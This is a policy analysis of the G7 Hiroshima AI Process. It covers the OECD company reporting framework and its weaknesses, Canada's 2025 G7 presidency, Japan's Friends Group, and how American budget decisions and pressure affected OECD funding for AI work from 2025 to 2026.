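The study by Bogen and colleagues has the broadest evidence on the framework's weaknesses. They read 24 reports, conducted interviews and received 110 responses to a survey of developers, companies that deploy AI, policymakers, researchers and public-interest groups. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the whole AI field. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, who contributed to the study, had joined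 Amazon's cloud division by the time it was published. The study is still quite critical of the large companies' reports.

Its most serious finding is that outsiders could verify very little. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores. The questions were part of the problem, because many of them covered only whether an organisation does something, not how.

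In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Amazon answered yes when asked whether it provides information about the sources of its training data. It referred to its service cards and technical documentation but named no source in that answer. Elsewhere it repeatedly directed readers to its own safety framework. The report also contains facts that others can follow up. For example, Amazon named METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Nemesys Insights as outside evaluators of its Nova Premier model.

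Other organisations besides Amazon relied on links, and about a third used them extensively. Some links replaced an answer instead of supporting it. A company can revise or delete a linked page after filing, which makes it harder to establish what it originally reported. Bogen and colleagues found that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail in the form itself, although they had the resources to give more.

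The reports are also difficult to compare. They range from 9 to 60 pages, and Anthropic's has 10. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as users of other companies' AI, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A customer cannot reliably tell from the reports whether OpenAI or Google tests its models more thoroughly.

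The OECD sometimes drew stronger conclusions than this evidence allows. When it released its analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. Companies described such steps in their reports, but the OECD had not checked whether the companies had taken them.

Supporters of the framework reply that its flexibility led companies to take part. The broad definition of advanced AI allowed organisations with small language models to participate alongside the largest developers. Some interviewees told Ema and colleagues that this ambiguity was an advantage, though others had struggled to understand the questions. With a stricter form, fewer companies might have taken part, and a school or a consultancy would have had to provide information it did not have.

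Participants were especially worried about rankings. When the researchers presented possible evaluation criteria and a sample ranking at the Tokyo meeting, some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues came to share much of this concern. They argue that companies would write their reports to score well, which would defeat the purpose of disclosure, and they prefer to leave audits to separate mechanisms. According to the OECD's summary, a ranking could also punish companies for being honest about their problems.

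The argument against rankings is fairly persuasive, but it doesn't justify leaving the reports unverified. An auditor can check whether a company carried out the tests it described without scoring it or comparing it with a competitor. Companies also have an interest in avoiding comparisons that would expose weak practices. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the open format could also discourage companies from taking part, because they had to spend time deciding what to include. This was especially hard for small companies, which had fewer policy staff.

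Bogen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the form would keep some open questions but add structured ones, minimum expectations and examples of good answers. Companies would state who, if anyone, had independently audited parts of their report and what the auditors had found. Separate guidance for developers and for companies that use their models would reduce irrelevant questions. Several of these changes would require more work from the OECD or the companies, and a few companies might stop filing as a result. That would be acceptable if the remaining reports became more useful, but less so if the largest developers left.

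Better reports would be useful only if people read them. About half of the survey respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and interviewees in the Tokyo study complained that even people within their own companies did not understand its importance. One thought that companies would have a much stronger reason to report if investors began to value it. Bogen and colleagues propose that governments in the Friends Group consider the quality of a company's report when they buy AI or choose partners. Japan, Canada or a European government could do this in its own purchasing without waiting for the United States to agree.

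## Canada's G7 presidency and Japan's Friends Group, 2025 to March 2026

Without American backing, the Hiroshima Process depended on other governments. Canada chaired the G7 in 2025 and worked inside the group, where it needed American agreement to every joint text. It got that agreement for texts that required little of anyone. Japan worked mainly through the Friends Group, whose members choose which projects to join and so cannot hold up the others. Japan brought in dozens of countries and several of the largest American developers, but membership gave them no new obligations.

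### Kananaskis and the AI Adoption Roadmap

G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Alberta, in June 2025. They could not agree on a general communiqué and instead issued six joint statements, on AI, quantum computing, critical minerals, wildfires, migrant smuggling and transnational repression (Reuters, *G7 leaders sign joint statements on critical minerals, AI*, 2025). The members were divided over trade and geopolitics that year. In *Taking Stock of Canada's 2025 G7 Presidency in the Digital Domain* (2025), Marconi, of the Italian research institute Istituto Affari Internazionali, calls their agreement on technology a "digital exception".

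*AI for Prosperity* (G7, 2025), the leaders' statement on AI, is mostly about getting people to use it. The leaders made commitments on public services, small and medium-sized businesses, energy, and partnerships with developing countries. Canada launched a competition, the GovAI Grand Challenge, and a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to find ways around obstacles to using AI in government. A new network of public-sector experts would compile a catalogue of AI tools that members could share.

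The AI Adoption Roadmap, an annex to the statement, deals with smaller businesses. In it the leaders planned to:

- support programmes that help businesses adopt AI, including access to computing power
- publish a "blueprint" of policy options and case studies, in co-operation with the OECD
- expand exchanges of students and skilled workers
- use the results of the Hiroshima Process to build trust in AI

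Under the annex's last heading, the G7 leaders promised to study the difficulties of deploying AI, publish a toolkit for businesses that deploy it, and "raise awareness" of the OECD's reporting framework. The last of these promises, which ends the annex, was their only commitment on the framework. The leaders had called on developers in October 2023 to commit to the Code of Conduct, but at Kananaskis they did not ask any company to file a report.

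The Roadmap also addressed a different audience. The Code is meant for organisations that develop advanced AI, and Canada's toolkit is for those that use it. A small manufacturer may well need such help, but it can do little about dangerous abilities in a model another company built.

### The Montréal declaration

The G7's industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montréal on 8 and 9 December and published the toolkit and the blueprint. A separate G7 (2025) statement presents the blueprint as a source of practical steps for businesses and policymakers.

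In their main declaration, the G7 ministers "recognize the role" of the reporting framework in building users' trust, "as well as the interest in its continued uptake" (G7, 2025). They didn't say whose interest they meant, and they didn't promise to recruit companies. They encouraged the OECD to make participation easier by writing guidance to help people understand the published reports. This addressed a weakness of the first reports, but guidance cannot establish whether a report is true, and the ministers didn't ask the OECD or anyone else to check the reports' accuracy.

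The Canadian texts are noticeably weaker than the two that ministers agreed during Italy's 2024 presidency, the Trento declaration and the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024) from Cernobbio.

| Meeting | Kind of AI the members wanted | Commitment on monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Trento, March 2024 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Develop tools to monitor how organisations apply the Code |
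| Cernobbio, October 2024 | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | Aim to advance the framework by the end of the year and develop a brand |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" | Raise awareness of the framework |
| Montréal, December 2025 | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" | Recognise its role and encourage the OECD to write guidance for readers |

The G7 ministers at Trento used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" more than a dozen times, but at Kananaskis in 2025 the leaders used "safe" only when they named an earlier G7 plan on AI and work. The Trento ministers also wanted "appropriate guardrails" and listed dangers such as disinformation, bias and threats to privacy. The Kananaskis leaders wrote of "negative externalities", an economist's term for costs that fall on other people. They used the word "risks" once, about the danger that developing countries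 would suffer disruption or be left out. The Montréal ministers still called for "risk-based approaches" to increase trust.

The commitments changed partly because there was less left to promise. In 2024 the ministers were asking for a tool, and by mid-2025 the OECD had built it and companies were using it. But the Trento ministers had also wanted monitoring to show the Code's "impact and effectiveness". The first reports had appeared by June 2025 and could have been a starting point for assessing this, yet neither Canadian text mentions such an assessment.

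### Whether Canada led

The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto project that tracks summit commitments, credits Canada with leadership on AI. It counts 47 AI commitments at Kananaskis in 2025, 36% of the summit's total, compared with 25 at Apulia in 2024 and six at Hiroshima in 2023. When Canada last hosted, at Charlevoix in 2018, leaders made 24 AI commitments, 21 of them about risks. The group says Canada deliberately moved the emphasis away from risks in 2025, and describes Trump as "fully on board" at both Charlevoix and Kananaskis.

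These counts are decent evidence that Canada could set an agenda, but poor evidence of how much the members took on, because a promise to raise awareness counts as much as a funded programme. The comparison with 2018 also weakens the argument that Canada had no choice. If Trump accepted 21 commitments on risk then, his presence alone cannot explain why the leaders made so few in 2025, though the technology and American policy had both changed a great deal in between.

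Outsiders had asked for more. In a statement to the leaders on 2 June, CAIDP urged them to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law and to require the termination of AI systems that evade human control. The G7 was unlikely to agree to that. *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, published by Tech Policy Press, more realistically proposed an evaluation process so that the framework would do more than gather information. The process would not have bound any state, but the Canadian texts contain nothing similar.

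The published texts do not show which government removed which words. American pressure is plausible, but Canada also had its own reasons to focus on adoption. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists C$174 million over three years for programmes that help smaller businesses adopt AI and commercialise research. Business groups also wanted a focus on adoption. Marconi matches several of the Kananaskis commitments to requests from the Business 7 and the Tech 7, which represent companies in G7 discussions.

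The United States and the other members could support the Roadmap by continuing their existing policies. ISED lists how each member was carrying it out, and most entries are national programmes. The American entry consists of the AI Action Plan, several executive orders, and the Genesis Mission, a project to train scientific models on government data. In the part on trust, ISED describes only the work of Canada's presidency, which it says "supported the continued uptake" of the reporting framework.

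Canada made its more specific agreements outside the full G7. On the first day of the Montréal meeting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a digital agreement with Germany and two with the EU. One of the EU agreements covered the adoption and responsible development of AI. The Canadian Press' *G7 digital, tech ministers' meeting in Montreal set to wrap up today* (2025) noted that the EU and the United States were deeply divided over AI regulation at the time. Solomon said the partnerships with the EU, Britain and Germany were strengthening "digital sovereignty", according to The Quantum Insider's *Canada, G7 Advance Quantum, AI and Digital Infrastructure Cooperation in Montréal Talks* (2025).

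Keeping the United States in the Montréal declaration was an achievement for Canada. The White House had complained about vague "codes of conduct" less than five months earlier, yet it joined a text that credits reporting under such a code with "reinforcing accountability". The Hiroshima Process therefore still had the formal support of all seven members when France took over the presidency. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI, resilience* reports that their ministers welcomed a revised framework in 2026.

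Canada led on AI adoption, but it mostly held the group together on the Hiroshima Process by asking less of the members. It recruited no large American developer to the reporting framework beyond those that had already pledged to file. A firmer text might have lost American support, and nobody can know whether Canada could have obtained one. But the members no longer committed to finding out whether the Code worked, which had been the purpose of the Italian project.

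### The Friends Group grows

Japan had begun looking for support outside the G7 while Biden was still president. Prime Minister Kishida announced the Friends Group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan chaired that year. *Australia joins Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives the initial membership as 49 countries and regions. The condition for joining, support for the "spirit" of the Hiroshima Process, was deliberately easy to meet.

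Officials from the group first met in person in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025, just over two weeks after Vance's speech in Paris. They presented their national AI policies, heard about the new reporting framework and visited a company and a research institute. On the second day Japan launched the Partners' Community for companies and organisations. Its two main aims, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, were to help member governments spread and apply the Hiroshima Process and to get more companies to take part in the reporting framework.

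Both bodies grew steadily over the next year.

| Date | Countries and regions in the Friends Group | Members of the Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 55 | 16 |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |

Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined the Friends Group between February and October 2025, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The group had 60 members on 20 February 2026 and 66 by the second Tokyo meeting, less than four weeks later, so the approaching meeting probably helped recruitment.

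The 16 founding partners included five American companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven Japanese ones. All 12 had already pledged to file reports under the reporting framework. The other four partners were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk management.

Later partners contributed less to the framework. Ten organisations joined between February and October 2025, but only Anthropic filed a report in the first round. The questionnaire was not designed for some of the others, such as the World Economic Forum and the UN Development Programme. But Adobe, Palo Alto Networks and the Japanese branches of Oracle and Box also joined without filing. Meta, the most notable company missing from the first round, was not on the October list of partners either.

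Adobe and Palo Alto Networks joined after the new US administration had made its views known, so American companies evidently saw no political danger in appearing on a Japanese government list. This is a small success for Japan. But membership requires little of companies, and some may have joined mainly to be on good terms with the government of a country whose market matters to them.

### The second Tokyo meeting and the Action Plan 2026

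The group met again in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Of its 66 members, 34 attended. Nine sent ministers or officials of similar rank: Japan, Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland. Japan was the only G7 country represented at that level. A larger share of the group's partners attended, 32 of 38, according to the *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026).

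The meeting produced an Action Plan for the coming year, which the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes as voluntary. Most of the document lists projects and those who offered to lead them. It sets no target for the number of company reports and no deadline for governments to act, and it includes no procedure for checking whether the projects took place.

Only the governments of Japan, Thailand, Egypt and Singapore lead projects under the plan. Singapore and Japan will compare the Hiroshima Code with the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), so that companies in the region can see where the two overlap. Singapore also proposed a workshop on how openly companies report the performance and safety of chatbots. Thailand will hold a second workshop on an OECD policy toolkit, with the OECD, Japan and the British foreign ministry, to test a prototype and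 collect Southeast Asian views.

Some partners made equally specific offers. SaferAI planned a workshop for the first half of 2026 on modelling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. Adobe proposed a seminar for later that year on technology that records where an image came from. Fayston, the Korean school that had filed a report in 2025, will write a paper comparing the reporting framework with how schools are run.

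Other entries describe work that organisations were already doing. Autodesk, an American design-software company, listed the transparency cards it had published for its products, and KDDI, a Japanese telecommunications company, pointed to its existing website on AI security. The UN Development Programme wrote that it would mobilise $10 billion to "unlock" 40 million jobs by 2035. That goal is far larger than anything else in the plan and hardly depends on the Friends Group.

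Terakawa (2026), in *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process*, sees the plan as a shift from setting principles to putting them into practice. That description fits the Southeast Asian projects, which could help officials who are writing their first AI rules. It fits the Code of Conduct less well. The project closest to the Code is a series of workshops, led by the OECD, Japan and Thailand, on the OECD principles, the reporting framework or both. Companies may learn how to file reports there, but no member government promised to ask its own companies to file them.

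### New Delhi and Japan's support for the OECD

Between the two Tokyo meetings, Japan used other countries' events to promote the reporting framework. At the AI summit in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, Japan's communications ministry co-hosted a discussion, "Advancing AI transparency in practice", with the OECD, Microsoft and the Indian company Infosys. According to the OECD, it covered how common ways of reporting and disclosing risks could help align national and regional rules.

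Three days later the council of GPAI, by then part of the OECD's AI work, met in the same city. According to its co-chairs' summary (GPAI 2026), the partnership's key projects included widening participation in the Hiroshima framework and making the framework easier to use. This mattered more than the panel because it put a G7 project on the agenda of a larger body with its own staff and committees. Japan had been working towards this result, but its part in the decision is unclear.

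Prime Minister Takaichi (2026) also sent the summit a message, *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit*, in which she announced that a leading Indian AI company had become a partner and said that Japan wanted to host a future AI summit as soon as possible. She did not name the company, but it was probably Infosys, which had filed a report in late 2025 and appears on CAIDP's later list of partners. The Japanese and Indian leaders later agreed, in a text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, to promote the Action Plan and bring more developing countries and companies into the process.

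Japan provides staff as well as publicity. It hosts one of the three centres that support GPAI's outside experts; the others are in Paris and Montréal. According to the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the centre's head, Harayama Yuko, took three colleagues to New Delhi and reported to the GPAI council on a study of how companies use AI agents; the study's cases were still being selected. Harayama also summed up the first Friends Group meeting and moderated discussions at the second, so the same small staff served both GPAI and the Friends Group. Canada and France contribute in a similar way through their own centres.

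Japan's AI budget for 2025 was 196.9 billion yen (about $1.3 billion), ISED reports. Of this, 178 billion yen was for innovation, and the remaining 18.9 billion yen, slightly less than a tenth of the total, was for AI safety and international co-operation together. The breakdown gives no separate amount for the OECD, so it is unclear from these figures whether Japan paid more as American support declined. Japan's contribution is clearest in the staff, meetings and diplomatic effort it provided year after year.

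### The American seat

The United States belongs to the Friends Group, at least formally. It was a member by February 2025 and was still on the Japanese ministry's list that October, nine months into the Trump administration. At Kananaskis, it also accepted a text naming the Friends Group among the initiatives through which the G7 would help developing countries.

There is little sign of American government activity beyond that. The United States sent nobody of ministerial rank to Tokyo in March 2026, and no American agency leads a project under the Action Plan. American companies and associations, however, account for nine of the 20 entries in the plan's annex, more than any other country's, while Japan's account for four.

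This suited Japan reasonably well. A joint G7 plan would have needed American consent, but in the Friends Group Japan could start a workshop with Thailand or Singapore whether or not the United States was interested. However, other members of the group could ignore the plan just as easily.

### Many members, few reports

Japan set an agenda more clearly than Canada did. Its G7 presidency ended in 2023, yet in March 2026 it could still bring officials from 33 other Friends Group members to Tokyo to discuss the Hiroshima Process, which it had started. No other G7 government built a comparable following for the process. The group includes many countries that had no part in writing the Code and could otherwise have looked to China or the UN for a model.

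The effect on companies was much smaller. Of the 25 reports in the first round, 20 came from G7 countries. By the end of the year, organisations in only five of the 50 non-G7 countries on the October list had filed, with one report from each country.

A low number was partly to be expected, because most of these countries have no developer of advanced AI and the OECD's eligibility rules excluded companies from some of them. Their governments may also have joined for the training and contacts Japan was offering, not to put pressure on their companies. If so, the group could be useful even if it produced no reports, but without them it could not show whether anyone followed the Code.

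Despite the rapid growth of early 2026, CAIDP counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May, the same number as in December. At the March meeting the OECD had announced a pilot of a shorter questionnaire, and some companies may have been waiting for it.

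## American money and political pressure at the OECD, 2025 and 2026

Canada's G7 presidency and Japan's Friends Group both relied on the OECD. Its members pay for much of its AI work, and the United States owes the largest share. American budget documents show no payment to the OECD in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, or from then until 1 March 2026. The OECD's AI work has continued, but the organisation publishes too little about its AI spending and staff for outsiders to rule out some damage.

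### How the OECD pays for its AI work

The OECD's core budget, Part I, pays for work on behalf of all 38 members. Members fund it through assessed contributions, which divide part of the cost equally and the rest according to the size of each economy. In 2023 the American share was 18.3%, according to the OECD. The other six G7 countries together owed a little over a third: Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.6%, the United Kingdom 5.5%, France 5.1%, Italy 3.9% and Canada 3.8%.

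Part II covers optional programmes, such as the International Energy Agency and the PISA tests of school pupils, which the participating countries pay for. Voluntary contributions come on top of both budgets. The EU is not a member state, so it pays no share of the core budget, but it can fund projects through voluntary contributions.

The OECD's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (2024) give the income from each source in 2023:

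| Source | Who pays | Income in 2023 | Connection with AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core budget (Part I) | All members | €207.3 million | Pays for central services and part of science and technology policy |
| Optional programmes (Part II) | Participating countries | €116.4 million | None of the 24 programmes has AI in its name |
| Voluntary contributions | Governments and other donors | €303.7 million | Pay for particular projects |

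The OECD's 2024 core budget was €229.9 million and its Part II budgets came to €122.1 million, €352 million in total. The United States owed about €42 million towards the core budget, based on its 2023 share of 18.3%.

The full American bill was larger. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, puts the State Department's funding for the OECD at $74.1 million, or nearly €70 million, in fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. The difference probably covers Part II programmes and pension costs.

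The OECD's accounts don't list AI spending separately. The closest category is science and technology policy, which probably covers most of the AI work along with many other subjects. The OECD spent €18.3 million on that category in 2023, with €8.5 million from the core budget and €9.8 million from voluntary contributions.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the AI work depended on the United States. If the OECD had lost all American funding for its core budget and spread the loss evenly, science and technology policy would have had about €1.5 million less, or 8% of its 2023 spending. That would have hurt the work without ending it, and projects with their own donors could have continued.

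The real effect could be larger because AI staff also depend on shared services funded by the core budget. The OECD spent about €70 million of core money on corporate services in 2023. Staff costs made up more than 70% of Part I spending, so a long funding gap would probably lead to fewer jobs.

### The tax dispute

Trump's first action against the OECD concerned tax. On 20 January 2025 he signed a memorandum telling it that its global tax deal had no force or effect in the United States, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations*. He also ordered an investigation into foreign tax rules that disproportionately affect American companies.

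Countries had agreed on the deal in 2021, partly to make large multinationals pay at least 15% tax on their profits wherever they operate. If one country taxed a company less than that, others could collect the difference. American companies could therefore owe this extra tax to foreign governments, which Republicans saw as an intrusion on American tax policy.

In July 2025, House Republicans introduced a bill to stop budget support for the OECD because they objected to the minimum tax and to taxes on digital services, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News in *US Leaving International Organizations One After Another... Pulling Out of OECD Too?* (2025). The newspaper also summarised their demand more narrowly, as no support for OECD activities "targeting US taxpayers". That narrower ban would still have allowed funding for work on AI.

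The bill, H.R. 4779, was the House's proposal for funding the State Department in 2026. The text on Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking website, funds American representation at certain international organisations separately from the dues paid to them. Congress could therefore stop paying an organisation and still fund the diplomats who attend its meetings.

The tax dispute had eased by early 2026. In June 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the main international charges under the minimum tax. In January 2026 the wider group of more than 140 countries that negotiates on tax through the OECD adopted such an arrangement. The United States had obtained much of what it wanted, yet three months later the administration again asked Congress for no money for the OECD, which suggests that tax was not its only reason for doing so.

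Withholding dues is also a poor way to punish the OECD for its tax work. In 2023 voluntary contributions covered 71% of its spending on taxation, compared with 54% for science and technology policy, which probably includes AI. If the OECD spread a shortfall in dues evenly across the core budget, tax work would lose a smaller share of its money than science and technology policy would. But a cut to AI work is only a risk, and neither the memorandum nor the reported aims of the House bill concerned AI.

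### The review and the 66 withdrawals

In February 2025 Trump ordered the State Department to review all international organisations and treaties the United States belonged to and recommend which ones to leave. The Center for Global Development noted that the review was due in early August. Trump announced the outcome on 7 January 2026, about five months late.

He told agencies to stop taking part in and funding 66 bodies, 31 of them part of the United Nations. The White House complained that many promoted "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". The OECD was not among the 66. The State Department's later budget request leaves open the possibility of funding for the OECD, but not for the International Cotton Advisory Committee, which was on the list.

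Most of the 66 were small. The Center for Global Development's *The US Is Staying in Most International Organizations, but Slashing Support* found that about two-thirds were not on the official list of organisations that the United States funded in 2023. Some were offices within larger UN bodies. The United States was withdrawing from 22 of the 160 organisations on that list, including the World Health Organization and UNESCO, which Trump had already decided to leave. Those 22 had received 4% of the money, or less than 1% without the WHO and UNESCO.

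The United States therefore stayed in the OECD after a review that had put its membership at real risk. But the think tank concluded that the country "still wants to play, but won't pay", and warned that a government can also weaken an organisation by staying in it without paying.

### What the administration requested and Congress approved

The United States pays its OECD dues from a State Department account called Contributions to International Organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* describes these assessed contributions as membership dues. Each year the president requests an amount for the account and Congress decides how much to provide. Congress can later cancel some of it through a rescission. The State Department makes the payments, and in 2025 and 2026 it did not spend everything Congress had provided.

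The account changed as follows. The 2025 request came from the Biden administration and the other two from the Trump administration.

| Fiscal year | President's request for the account | Amount in Congress | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1.68 billion | $1.54 billion, of which Congress later cancelled $202 million | No payment shown |
| 2026 | $264 million | $1.39 billion | Nothing requested; no payment shown by 1 March 2026 |
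| 2027 | $292 million | $310 million in the House bill | Nothing requested |

In 2025 the administration cut the account further without waiting for Congress. On 28 August Trump proposed cancelling another $521 million, about a third of the original amount. The administration withheld the money while the proposal was pending, and nearly all of it expired when the fiscal year ended a month later. Critics call this a "pocket rescission" because the president proposes it so late that Congress has little time to respond.

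Congress had also cancelled all of a separate $437 million fund for voluntary contributions in July. According to the Center for Global Development, the United States had used it to fund bodies such as the UN Development Programme. There is no published evidence that the OECD's AI work had received any of this money.

For 2026 the administration proposed to fund only seven of the 46 organisations that the account covered, and the OECD was not one of them. Congress largely rejected the proposal and provided more than five times the amount requested. It passed the final bill with bipartisan support about eight weeks before the next request, according to *Proposed Cuts to Diplomacy and International Assistance Out of Step* (2026) by USGLC, which campaigns for spending on diplomacy and foreign aid.

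The administration tried again in April, when the State Department's *FY2027 Department of State Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) proposed cutting the account by 79%. It again named seven priorities: NATO, NATO's parliamentary assembly, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the chemical weapons watchdog, and the UN agencies for atomic energy, civil aviation and shipping. It again proposed no money for the OECD, although the Department asked for authority to pay additional dues from another fund if it wished.

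The ITU's place on this list is odd, because the AI Action Plan criticises Chinese influence on standards. The administration may have wanted to keep its influence where it expected Chinese opposition, but its budget would still have supported the ITU, where China has a vote, and not the OECD, which excludes China.

House support for the OECD's dues was much weaker than the 2026 law had suggested. The House bill for 2027 provides $310 million for the account, $1.1 billion less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs Summary*. If the seven priorities received everything the administration requested for the account, about $18 million would remain for all other organisations, about a quarter of what the OECD alone received in 2024.

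The House planned to cut the rest of the foreign affairs budget less deeply. The House Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2027* sets total funding only 6% below the 2026 level. The proposed cut to international dues therefore reflected priorities more than an attempt to save money across the board.

### Whether the United States paid its dues

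The best evidence for 2025 is the State Department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025), a spending plan sent to Congress and dated 11 September, near the end of the fiscal year. It lists $446.9 million in payments to 11 organisations and plans for another $311.5 million. The OECD appears in neither list.

The plan included money for many smaller organisations. The Department intended to pay the International Copper Study Group its remaining $33,000 and the International Seed Testing Association its $16,000. It also planned to carry $95.7 million into 2026, more than the OECD had received in 2024. A lack of money therefore cannot fully explain why the plan omitted the OECD.

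The State Department's 2027 budget request confirmed the result, showing no money for the OECD in fiscal year 2025. It lists the OECD's amount for 2026 as undecided. By 1 March the Department had paid $247.3 million from the account, mainly to the UN, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the International Labour Organization and the Organization of American States, and had not decided how to use more than $1.2 billion.

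The United States could still pay its 2025 dues from the 2026 budget, because the OECD charges members by calendar year and a late payment could cover the earlier bill. The Department said that organisations with undecided amounts might still receive money, and it listed the OECD among them after Congress passed the 2026 law. Any restriction in that law evidently did not rule out all payments.

No public record shows whether the State Department paid the OECD after 1 March 2026, or how much it owed by the end of the year. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described limits on American funding for two other organisations, which help prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Both were among the State Department's seven priorities, and if they could not count on full payment, the OECD had little reason to expect it.

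Congress cut the account as a whole, and the published figures do not assign a specific share of the cuts to the OECD. The administration's requests to give the organisation nothing were only proposals. The loss shown in the records, at least up to March 2026, came from the State Department's decision not to pay. This administration or a later one could reverse that decision without a new law as long as the money remained available.

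The OECD could probably manage for a time without dues from the United States, its largest member. It had €339.5 million in unrestricted cash at the end of 2023. But most of its general cash came from voluntary contributions that donors had paid in advance. The OECD would eventually need that money for the donors' projects, so it could not permanently replace the American dues.

### Whether the OECD did less AI work

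The OECD's visible output gives little reason to think that the loss of American money or political pressure affected its work on AI. After Trump took office, the OECD ran the whole first round of company reports and worked with Canada and Japan on their projects. In 2026 it developed version 2.0 of the questionnaire. It did much of this after the American payments had stopped.

The OECD plans its work in two-year programmes, which weakens this evidence. The accounts for 2023 refer to a 2023-24 programme, and the Council approved the first year's budget in 2022. On that schedule, members would have settled the main plans for 2025 before they knew that the American money might not arrive. Many voluntary contributions also last several years. A shortage that began in 2025 might therefore have little effect on publications until 2027 or later.

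Staffing changes could reveal a problem earlier, but the OECD does not regularly publish how many people work on AI. Its published headcount covers the whole Secretariat, so a unit could lose several specialists without a noticeable change in that number. The unit could also keep publishing for a while by finishing reports the specialists had started.

The most useful recent evidence on the organisation's finances is the OECD's *Corporate Reform and Management Excellence Agenda* (2026), which the Secretary-General prepared for a ministerial meeting in June. It lists several savings:

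- a smaller communications department, which saves €9.7 million a year, half of the previous cost
- changes to pensions, which should save the core budget €253 million over 30 years
- a new plan for office space, which could avoid up to €139 million in costs over 11 years

The OECD presented these as part of reforms it had begun in 2021, before Trump returned to office, so they are not evidence of emergency cuts in response to the United States. The paper does not mention American dues, but this is weak reassurance, because the Secretary-General was writing for ministers from every member country and had good reason not to start an argument with the largest contributor.

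The communications savings have another cause, but they could still affect the Hiroshima Process, because a smaller department may find it harder to publicise the company reports. The OECD has tried to compensate by making all its publications free and redesigning its website.

A large fall in the OECD's AI output up to late 2026 is unlikely. Smaller losses are quite possible, such as a delayed study, a vacant post or a project that nobody proposed because there was no money for it, but public records would rarely show them.

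### Whether American pressure changed the content

The United States could influence the OECD's AI work without cutting its budget. American officials had instructions to oppose burdensome regulation, and they could hold up new texts because the Council acts by mutual agreement.

The same rule protects older texts such as the OECD AI Principles, which the United States could not rewrite unless other members accepted the new version. American pressure is therefore more likely to affect new recommendations than the existing standards on human rights, transparency and safety.

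The OECD's publications since January 2025 do not show a clear change of direction. Its September 2025 analysis focused on how companies manage risk, a subject Vance had treated with some contempt in Paris. Later that year it worked with Canada on helping businesses adopt AI, which was much closer to the American position. But Canada had requested that work as G7 chair and had its own economic reasons for wanting it.

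The shorter questionnaire is also poor evidence of American influence. Companies had complained about repetition since the 2024 pilot, when Biden was still president, so the OECD had a good reason to shorten it regardless of the White House's criticism of voluntary codes.

No one has published an example of the United States offering to pay its dues in return for a change to an OECD document on AI. Such a bargain could stay private, since outsiders rarely see governments' comments on early drafts. Officials could also plausibly have avoided a difficult subject because they hoped the United States would start paying again, but a researcher would need drafts or interviews with the people involved to show this.

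The pressure could also benefit the OECD's AI work. If the OECD wants to convince the Trump administration of its value, it might put more effort into AI adoption, investment and technical standards. The AI unit could then keep its funding while its priorities changed. The budget total would not show this influence, so the content of the next two-year programme will be important.

### Who else paid

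Other donors were already important before the American payments stopped. Voluntary contributions rose by 13% between 2022 and 2023, to €303.7 million, and they paid for slightly more than half of the spending on science and technology policy. The importance of voluntary contributions to the AI work in 2026 therefore does not by itself show that other governments were replacing American money.

The EU helped to pay for an OECD publication on AI, according to a notice in the publication (OECD, 2026). Japan also supported the OECD's AI work through its meetings and staff. Neither example shows that the donor gave more because the United States had stopped paying.

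Replacing the American core contribution would be a larger commitment. If the other 37 members shared the missing €42 million in proportion to their existing dues, each would have to pay about 22% more. Japan's share would rise by about €4.4 million a year and France's by about €2.6 million. Governments can afford this, but many would find it hard to explain to their parliaments why they were paying the American share. No published decision shows that the members have agreed to do so.

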